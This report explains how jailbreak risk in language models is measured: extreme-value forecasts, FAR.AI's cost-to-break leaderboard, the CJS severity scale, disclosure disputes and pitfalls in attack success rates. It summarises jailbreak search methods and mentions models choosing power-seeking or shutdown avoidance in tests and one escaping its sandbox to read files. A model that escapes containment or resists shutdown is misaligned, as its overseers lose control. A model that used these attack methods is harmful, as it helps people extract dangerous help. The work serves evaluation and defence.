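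The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. The analyst takes the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and gives each a score, −log(−log p), where p is the prompt's elicitation probability. For many distributions, these scores fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest score, and therefore the highest elicitation probability, in a much larger set of prompts.

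Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so testing ten times as many prompts multiplied the exponent by three-quarters. The straight line means each further tenfold increase does the same, which gives exponents of −2.25 and then −1.69. The worst of 10,000 prompts should work about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

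To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to answer each query with a particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The average miss, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more.

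About 34% of the forecasts were too low. An unbiased method would give forecasts that were too low half the time, so this one tends to overestimate risk. The simpler method that Jones and colleagues compared it with was too low 72% of the time. A release board that relies on a single forecast still has roughly a one-in-three chance of being falsely reassured. A report to the board should present a forecast of 1% as "probably between 0.1% and 10%" and state how often the actual risk has fallen outside that range.

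Using a single sentence made the experiment practical, because the sentence's likelihood can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without repeated attempts. But this method leaves out every other wording of the same dangerous answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled each query 100 times or more and searched the answers for a telling keyword. They forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

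Risk depends on all the queries users send, not only the worst one. If n users each send a different query once, and query i has probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can approach certainty even if each query rarely produces a harmful answer. Harm can occur even without an attacker. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those businesses use to set up an assistant, and forecast the highest chance that any of them would lead a model to choose, for example, to gain power or avoid being switched off. These forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but the test used multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to what a model does in real work.

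### Attackers who learn, and use that changes

These forecasts all assume an attacker who keeps drawing prompts from the same source and learns nothing from the results. Real attackers change methods when something fails, and their chance of success can rise with each attempt. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 warns that determined attackers with enough time will probably do better than the benchmark figures, and that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

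A red team can respond by measuring an adaptive attacker directly. In coding tasks, an attacking program that refined its prompt injections succeeded against Opus 4.5, with extended thinking enabled, on 0.3% of single attempts and 10.0% of the time within 200 attempts. These rates are for one attacker, though, and Feng and colleagues' formula doesn't show how to extend them to 2,000 attempts, because it assumes that the chance of reaching a given goal stays the same across attempts.

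Dependence between attempts can also make a forecast too high. Ten small variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason, so they add less risk than ten independent attempts would. The developer may notice the attack and block the account. Anthropic makes this point in the Opus 5 system card, where it calls its own tests deliberately permissive. The test attacker practises on the exact scenarios and gets many tries, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt.

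The number of attempts in a report should therefore come from the threat model, the description of who attacks and with what means. Thousands of attempts are realistic for someone who has downloaded an open model, because nobody monitors their use. Someone who emails hidden instructions to one company's assistant may get only a few. But if the same attacker puts the instructions on a popular web page, they get another attempt, with no extra effort, each time an AI agent reads the page.

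Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use differ from test queries only in number. Feng and colleagues make a similar assumption and warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack, so a new set needs a new estimate. Test queries taken from a small public trial resemble real use more closely than invented ones, but they can't show how use will change later. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release. The developer would track the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries, refit the line as new kinds of query appear, and estimate how much longer the model can run before the risk passes an agreed limit.

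## The security view: report whether it can be broken and at what cost

Security testers mainly want to know whether any attack works, and care much less about how often the others fail. When Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 met their standard for a universal jailbreak. An attacker needs only one of those 18, and can reuse it for many harmful requests or share it, so Gemini is less well defended than the other 982 results make it look.

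An average over attacks also depends on which attacks the testers include. Adding 9,000 useless jailbreaks to the test would cut the share that are universal from 1.8% to 0.18% without making Gemini safer. Real attackers drop what fails and adapt to each target, so NIST argues that security tests have to keep changing too.

A plain yes or no is not much use either, because the answer is so often yes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) reported that the red team he leads at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had broken every model it had tried. Under the security view, a report therefore states how much time, skill or money a break takes. A release board can compare those requirements with the resources of the attackers in its threat model. Almost anyone can afford a break that costs $100, but one that takes specialists a month is beyond most individuals, though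 probably not beyond a government.

### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI launched a public ranking of models on this basis in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These techniques combine into more than 100 million jailbreaks, and the team assembled 1,000 of them at random. One experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work.

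The 360 goals fall into five domains with 72 goals each. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and half openly state a harmful intent. Running every jailbreak on every goal would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight goals per domain. They tried those that worked on at least half of these on 24 new goals, then tested the ones that passed that round on all 72, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applied.

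| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| Estimated cost of the first: chemical | $102 | $307 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
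| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

FAR.AI calculated its headline figures of $58 and $278 by dividing the total spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker may need only one, and some of those found were near-copies of each other, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who takes jailbreaks in random order, tries each on eight goals and drops any that fail on more than half. The attacker then tests each survivor on about 100 goals to be reasonably sure it is universal, and stops at the first that passes. The cost is roughly the price of one attempt, times the number of attempts per jailbreak, times the number of jailbreaks tried, with an adjustment for near-copies.

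Grok's weakest domain differs between the two calculations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as the cheapest domain, at $24. But cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke when measured by the cost of the first jailbreak. This is probably because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variants of a few ideas, which lowers the average cost without making the first one easier to find. A report that gives a price should state whether it is the average cost per jailbreak or the cost of the first.

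The biology results may partly reflect errors in the automated judging. Timm and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it passed three automated checks. Judged against human reviewers' decisions, the checks wrongly passed 2.3% of failed attempts but missed 23.6% of real successes, including 20 out of 60 in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology goal would score about 67% and would not count as universal. The misses can't have been entirely even, because the same checks recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. There is also evidence that the safeguards are stronger in biology than in the other domains. When the team sent the biology goals without any jailbreak, filters blocked more than 80% of requests to Grok and nearly all requests to Gemini before either model could answer. In the other domains,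 Gemini's filters blocked almost nothing.

Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, replied that not all jailbreaks are equally severe. This is a fair criticism of a jailbreak count, and the test did not measure severity. The judges checked that an answer was detailed and relevant, but not that it was correct or more helpful to an attacker than other sources. The difficulty is deciding who should assess severity. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, objects that developers evaluate reported jailbreaks privately and have an incentive to play them down. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so neither side is neutral. The next section covers attempts to grade severity openly.

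For ministers, the lowest price in the table may matter most. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the public is only as safe as the weakest capable model the attacker can reach. A developer that raises the cost of breaking its own model from $5,000 to $50,000 protects its product, but the public gains little if a rival model with similar abilities costs $102 to break.

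### When the search finds nothing

The entries marked ">" are what medical statisticians call right-censored. If a study ends while some patients are still alive, researchers know only that those patients survived past its end. Similarly, if a red team spends $5,000 on attacks and finds no universal jailbreak, it should report the cost of finding one as "more than $5,000". It should not call the model "unbreakable", because attacks it didn't try might work.

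Suppose a red team has $5,000 to spend on each of three models. It breaks the first for $400 and the second for $2,600, but runs out of money before breaking the third. Counting the third as $5,000 gives an average of $2,667, which is too low because the third model's true cost is higher. Leaving it out gives an even lower average of $1,500. The median of $2,600 is safe to report because it would be the same however much more the third model would have cost.

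"More than $5,000" describes one unsuccessful search, and another attacker using the same method might be luckier. If a first break cost $1,670 on average, a $5,000 search would still find nothing about 5% of the time. So we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average cost is at least about $1,670, a third of the money spent.

FAR.AI's $14,200 figure comes from this kind of calculation. If none of 1,000 jailbreaks works, up to about three in 1,000 of the same kind could still work, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident an attacker would need to spend at least $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists. Their method supports a weaker claim, because it sets a minimum for the average cost and not for every attacker's cost. If the average were $14,200, about four in ten attackers would succeed for half that or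 less. All 12 censored entries show the same amount, so the table is not evidence that Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as Claude's. The section on clean results discusses how much an unsuccessful search proves.

### Hours of expert work

The AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to break a model by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric", but it shows large differences. On one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the gap to developers deliberately investing in protection against a narrow set of requests. A system card can therefore truthfully describe strong safeguards while people on social media post toxic output from the same model within days. A report that gave one time for the whole model would overstate its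 protection against some harms or understate it against others.

Times also vary between developers, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours for their latest models. For two models released six months apart, the time rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as a 40-fold difference in expert effort. This is real progress, but the two figures measure different work. The team spent the 10 minutes applying a public attack it already knew, so that figure excludes the time someone else spent inventing the attack.

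The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, in more recent cyber tests, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. According to Penligent, a security vendor citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

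FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, far below $14,200. The two results can both be right, because OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's findings and FAR.AI probably tested a stronger system, although the institute could not verify the final fix for GPT-5.5. The attackers also differed, since Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from a target's responses. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave explains that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. A board that saw only the leaderboard could easily be falsely reassured that any attacker would have to spend $14,200.

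### How stable is a price?

The money and time needed to break a model depend heavily on the attacker's skill and methods. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, so someone with that expert's skill would probably need only one or two tries. An attacker who skips the quick first check and fully tests every jailbreak would pay a median of $925 across Grok's five domains instead of $164, and $3,300 instead of $393 for Gemini. The time needed also depends on the attacker's tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how Davies's team used a custom program to send one model thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. A jailbreak that takes six hours with such tools could take weeks for people who have to build them first.

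Timm and colleagues reply that their prices are meant for comparing models and are not what a real attacker would pay. Changing the assumptions in their formula never changed the order of the models. This is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on the arithmetic, but weaker evidence that it would hold for other attackers, because every version of the calculation used results from the same toolkit. A report should therefore describe the attackers next to the price, including their skill, their tools and whether they could adapt to the model's responses.

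The effort needed to break a system can also drop suddenly. FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so attackers didn't need to discover anything new. Automation can have a similar effect. More than 3,700 hours of human red teaming had produced only one fully successful attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated method that beat them. Anyone who had used those 3,700 hours as an estimate of the effort required would have had to revise it immediately.

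Developers can raise the price of a successful attack again by fixing what testers find. OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier rounds on GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked. Because a measured price can go out of date, a buyer who signs a two-year contract should ask for a new measurement after each major update or newly published attack.

Measuring how much effort it takes to break a model is more work than measuring how often attacks succeed. FAR.AI's tests covered seven models, while Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt for 54 models. On chemical misuse, that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such rates make it easy to follow progress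 from one model to the next, but they don't show how long an attacker would need to find a jailbreak that works reliably, which is what a security tester wants to know.

A high price also does not rule out failures that need no attack. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 goals to each model ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 goals, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. GPT-5.6 Sol's single failure was in cyber, where the table lists the cost of a universal jailbreak as above $14,200. Both results can be correct, because an attacker with one goal does not need a method that works on most of the others.

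A model can give ordinary users dangerous advice or leak their data even if they never try to break it. Timm and colleagues accept this limit and set their standard only for deliberate misuse. A hospital buying an assistant for its patients would need to know both how often such failures happen in normal use and the cost of an attack.

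## The severity view: report a graded judgement of harm

A release board may know how often a jailbreak works and how hard it is to find, but not what an attacker gains from it. Suppose one jailbreak works 90% of the time but produces only what any security textbook contains, while another works 2% of the time but reveals an unknown flaw in software that hospitals run. A report that gave only the success rates would lead the board to worry more about the first, although the second could do more harm.

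Cautious safeguards make success rates even harder to interpret. Anthropic sets the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" lets fewer harmful requests through. A jailbreak that gets past the margin may only make the model find a flaw that other tools can already find. In a success rate, it can count the same as a jailbreak that makes the model write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. A developer that widens the margin therefore gives red teams more blocked requests to get through, although the model is no more dangerous.

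The severity view's answer is to have someone with expert knowledge judge the harm a jailbreak makes possible and report a grade.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners after the US government restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, so averaging the levels would be meaningless.

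A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes. The table combines the July draft with an outline that Anthropic published in June:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
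| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain concerns hacking skill and ease of weaponization skill with language models, so a jailbreak can greatly help expert hackers and still be hard to use.

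The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. According to Anthropic's *attack navigator*, older formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. On the CJS scale, only capability gain works this way. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A zero for discoverability adds nothing to the total, so a jailbreak known only to its finder can still get a serious grade, which is sensible because the jailbreak could leak.

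The drawback of adding scores is that a high score on one axis can offset a low score on another. A well-known trick with a modest gain could reach the same total as a secret technique with a large gain. The developer would need to block the well-known trick at once, but might have time to design a thorough fix for the secret one. A report should therefore print all four scores next to the level.

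Graders may raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it include a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon and one that becomes much worse when combined with other known weaknesses. This rule protects against false reassurance after scoring, but it does not stop a grader from choosing low scores in the first place.

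The scale gives unsurprising results at the extremes. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### The same output at two dates

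Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use to record what they do. Attackers could use the flaw to steal data or install ransomware. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* estimates that 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered the flaw in late 2021.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak is serious. Anthropic then imagines a jailbroken model that finds the same flaw today. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the ratings differ because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

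Log4Shell itself still has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws. CVSS grades the flaw, while CJS grades how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do. But a minister who reads "CJS-0" beside the name of a notorious vulnerability could easily conclude that it no longer matters. A report needs to give each CJS level with a date and a list of the tools the grader compared the model with.

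The comparison with existing tools creates another problem when several models have weak safeguards. Timm and colleagues estimated that a first universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker $206. If a grader counts what attackers can get from Grok as an existing capability, a jailbreak that extracts the same help from a second or third model adds little and gets a low grade. Every grade could be correct even though attackers can get all the help they want. The scale is more useful to a developer deciding how urgently to fix a jailbreak than to a minister who wants to know how much danger the public is in.

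Grades can also rise over time. A confidential technique that leaks onto a forum gains points for discoverability even though the model hasn't changed.

### Where probability enters

The CJS scale has no axis for success rate, but reliability affects the grade indirectly. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 20 vulnerabilities and only two are real. An attacker needs expertise to pick out the two, so the capability gain is lower than if all 20 were real. Having to retry many times also lowers the score for ease of weaponization.

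But a grader may raise the final level because of a single severe result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that found it is unreliable. This exception makes sense for discoveries because an attacker who has learned of the flaw doesn't need the jailbreak to work again. Reliability matters more when the attacker needs the model's help repeatedly, for example to adapt an attack to each new victim.

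The June outline's treatment of retries is less convincing. The axis is supposed to measure human effort, but the outline gives "many retries" as a reason for a low score. If a jailbreak works on 10% of independent attempts, an attacker has a 99% chance of at least one success within 44 attempts. A program can make those attempts in minutes, with almost no human effort, unless the developer blocks the account first. Two careful graders could disagree about such a jailbreak, and the one who counted retries would understate the risk from an automated attacker.

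Readers also can't work out the success rate from the level. A CJS-2 jailbreak might give modest help every time or serious help occasionally. A release board deciding how much monitoring to add needs the level, the success rate and the number of attempts used to estimate that rate.

Some similar-looking grades involve no judgement of severity. The *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry consortium, also uses five grades, but bases them on the share of a model's responses that break no safety rule. It compares this share with and without well-known public jailbreaks and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". A buyer who compared a five-level grade from each scheme would be comparing a frequency with a judgement of harm.

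### What happened to CVSS

Software security has used severity grades for nearly two decades. CVSS scores each flaw from 0 to 10, and companies and governments came to set repair deadlines by that score. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), the score describes severity "in a vacuum", leaving out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The newsletter cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing them at random. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision procedure based on more of the circumstances.

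Another response was to add a probability. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same risk with one-eighth of the repair work that a CVSS-based strategy requires. However, EPSS does not account for how much a particular organisation depends on the affected machine.

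Part of this criticism doesn't apply to jailbreaks. Security teams use CVSS to rank thousands of flaws, whereas a release board usually reviews a few jailbreaks and can discuss each one. The CJS scale also includes some of what CVSS scores leave out, because it compares the jailbreak with existing tools. But none of its axes covers whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. Anthropic's June outline does mention active use against power grids or banks as an example of what the most severe class might involve.

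The scale also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is a far greater risk on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. The developer can't know every customer's set-up, so a bank or hospital has to adjust the rating for its own. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't, because most never did so for CVSS scores.

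### Safety cases

A reader who doubts a grade can't tell from one digit where the judgement went wrong. A safety case sets out the whole judgement as a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It divides that claim into narrower claims, each with its own evidence. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write safety cases for their regulators.

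A developer might claim that releasing a model will give criminals little help with ransomware, and give three reasons: a universal jailbreak is expensive to find, monitoring would catch most people who used one, and the answers they got would add little to public tools. The price of a jailbreak is evidence for the first reason, and a severity grade is evidence for the third. If a red team later finds a CJS-3 jailbreak, a regulator can see which part of the argument has failed and what the rest now has to support.

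The structure of the argument affects its strength. Suppose each of the three supporting claims independently has a 90% chance of being true. The main claim then has a 73% chance of holding if it needs all three, and a 99.9% chance if any one is enough. In practice the claims are rarely independent, since a mistake about who the attackers are could undermine all three.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much the same form, though its numbered claims about misalignment concern the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, not jailbreaks. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, calling such misalignment "unlikely" in two and only "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims, which is reasonable only if they rest on largely separate evidence.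 Readers can check whether they do, because the report sets out each claim separately. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

An earlier document by Anthropic applies this approach to misuse. It describes the threat model and the safeguards, presents red-team results as evidence that the safeguards work, and assesses whether they are sufficient. But a safety case takes far longer to read than a grade, and the developer who writes it usually wants to release the model.

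### Who assigns the grade

A developer has the same conflict of interest when it grades the harm done by its own model. Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident "low severity". That may well be right, but the company had an interest in a low rating.

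In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that developers have a reputational incentive to play down jailbreaks, since companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Many developers also keep their grading rules secret, and a finding that one treats as top severity may barely concern another.

Published scoring rules also differ. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from an organisation that pays bounties for jailbreaks, scores them from 0 to 10 and gives 40% of the weight to how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. A jailbreak that affects many models can therefore score higher under 0DIN's rules but lower on the CJS scale, where help available from many models can count as a smaller capability gain. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, proposes four axes, including "depth", which is whether a jailbreak survives beyond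 a single answer into a long conversation or an extended task. CJS has no separate axis for depth.

Confidentiality terms can keep even an honest grade from reaching officials. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms restrict disclosure even of jailbreaks it has fixed, unless it consents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that such terms can indefinitely prevent researchers from telling governments, and leave it unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Other companies offer researchers less. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

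Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, because a jailbreak that becomes public before it is fixed can help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and ask for narrower agreements. Researchers would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret, but could inform governments and other affected developers, and could describe their findings in general terms after a fix. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

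Anthropic has met some of these objections in cybersecurity. CJS is a public set of grading rules, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it. Researchers can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. This reporting programme pays nothing and covers only that model. Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of "significant" jailbreaks, but it still decides which ones qualify.

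Outside grading would deal with the conflict of interest more directly. CNAS wants the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, try them on other models and grade them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Until one exists, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

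As of early December 2026, the CJS scale still appeared to be in its July draft, and there was no sign of another developer publishing grades using it.

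## What an attack success rate measures, and when two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, like Kaur, stress that an attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model, so two equally safe models can get different rates. Release boards tend to read a rate as a fact about the model, and buyers comparing two models tend to assume that the one with the lower rate is safer, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published rates often support neither conclusion. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) make similar criticisms, but they also give the counterargument that even a small, imperfect test can reveal a large difference and that machine learning has often advanced with flawed measurements.

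### The quantity behind the rate

Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug in a medical trial survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard drug. Each percentage estimates the survival rate in a wider population of patients. Statisticians call that unknown rate the estimand. If the 65% were for two-year survival and the 40% for three-year survival, comparing them would not show which drug was better, however many patients took part.

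In red teaming, the estimand is the true probability of success, α. Chouldechova and colleagues define it with a "probabilistic threat model", which has three parts:

- The success criteria determine which responses really count as harmful.
- The goal distribution describes which harmful requests the rate is meant to cover, and how common each one is.
- The conditions include the attacker's method, access, information and resources.

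α is the probability that an attacker working under those conditions reaches a goal drawn at random from the distribution. A red team can't observe it directly, so it uses a judge in place of the true success criteria and a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution.

Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands) are worth comparing for the decision at hand. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately measures its estimand. Running the same test on both models doesn't guarantee either condition. For example, if a developer has trained its newer model on the test prompts, a lower rate may only mean that the model has learned to handle those particular prompts.

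### 392 attempts against one

The paper's main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who introduced a jailbreak that changes only the settings controlling how a model picks its words. On a version of Llama 2, they reported success on 89% of goals, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

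But their method had far more chances to succeed. For each goal, it sampled eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and passed the most promising one to the judge. GCG refined its string over 500 steps, but the researchers then sampled only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The new method may still be better, but the 89% and 31% rates don't establish that because they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by also giving GCG 392 attempts, using strings from its 500 steps.

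Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from repetition alone. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of that study's 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, in its original wording. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others less than 60%.

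The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the temperature to an unusually high 2.0, which an attacker can do only where the developer allows it. Still, the result is a good reason to report any jailbreak's success rate next to the rate for the plain request, repeated the same number of times.

Readers cannot reliably tell from a technical label how many attempts a rate allows. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals for which at least one attempt succeeded, while another uses it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak across all goals. A report should state the counting rule in words.

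Two tests with the same number of attempts can still produce different success rates if their other conditions differ. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message.

The form of the attack can even change which model looks safest. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models for the technology company Cisco, using both single prompts and conversations in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate on single prompts, at 2.19%, but 11.16% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations, at 7.89%, so a buyer looking for the lowest rate would choose a different model depending on which test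 the report included. Settings mattered too. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations by 45 percentage points.

### Which requests the rate covers

The goal distribution is the population of requests that the rate is supposed to describe. Suppose a model complies with 2% of requests about weapons and 40% of requests for adult content. A test with equal numbers of each gives a rate of 21%, while a test with nine weapons requests for every adult-content request gives 5.8%. Both rates are correct, but either could wrongly alarm a regulator worried about weapons, because most of the successes in both tests come from adult-content requests.

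A developer that wants to know how often its model will fail in ordinary use should sample the requests that users actually send. To measure failures under deliberate misuse, it should sample the goals of the attackers in its threat model. Many public test sets represent neither population, because their creators just wrote prompts under a list of headings. This also makes it unreliable to compare a model's rates under two headings. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing a novice's test in one subject with a graduate's test in another.

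Such sets include some harmless prompts labeled as harmful. Without any jailbreak, the models tested by Chu and colleagues complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 requests, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. One request in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which the developers' policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten prompts in the political category against OpenAI's policy. They found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several were only questions about whether the model could produce campaign material. Yet Chu and colleagues had cited a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that jailbreaks could defeat OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. The check covered only one category in full, so it doesn't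 show what share of all 160 prompts was harmless. Readers can do a similar rough check if a report prints a few typical goals, including some from the category with the highest rate.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a rate

A judge can miss a real success or count a failed attempt as a success. If each goal gets one attempt, the rate that a red team should expect to measure is:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

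The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it labels as successes. As before, α is the true probability of success.

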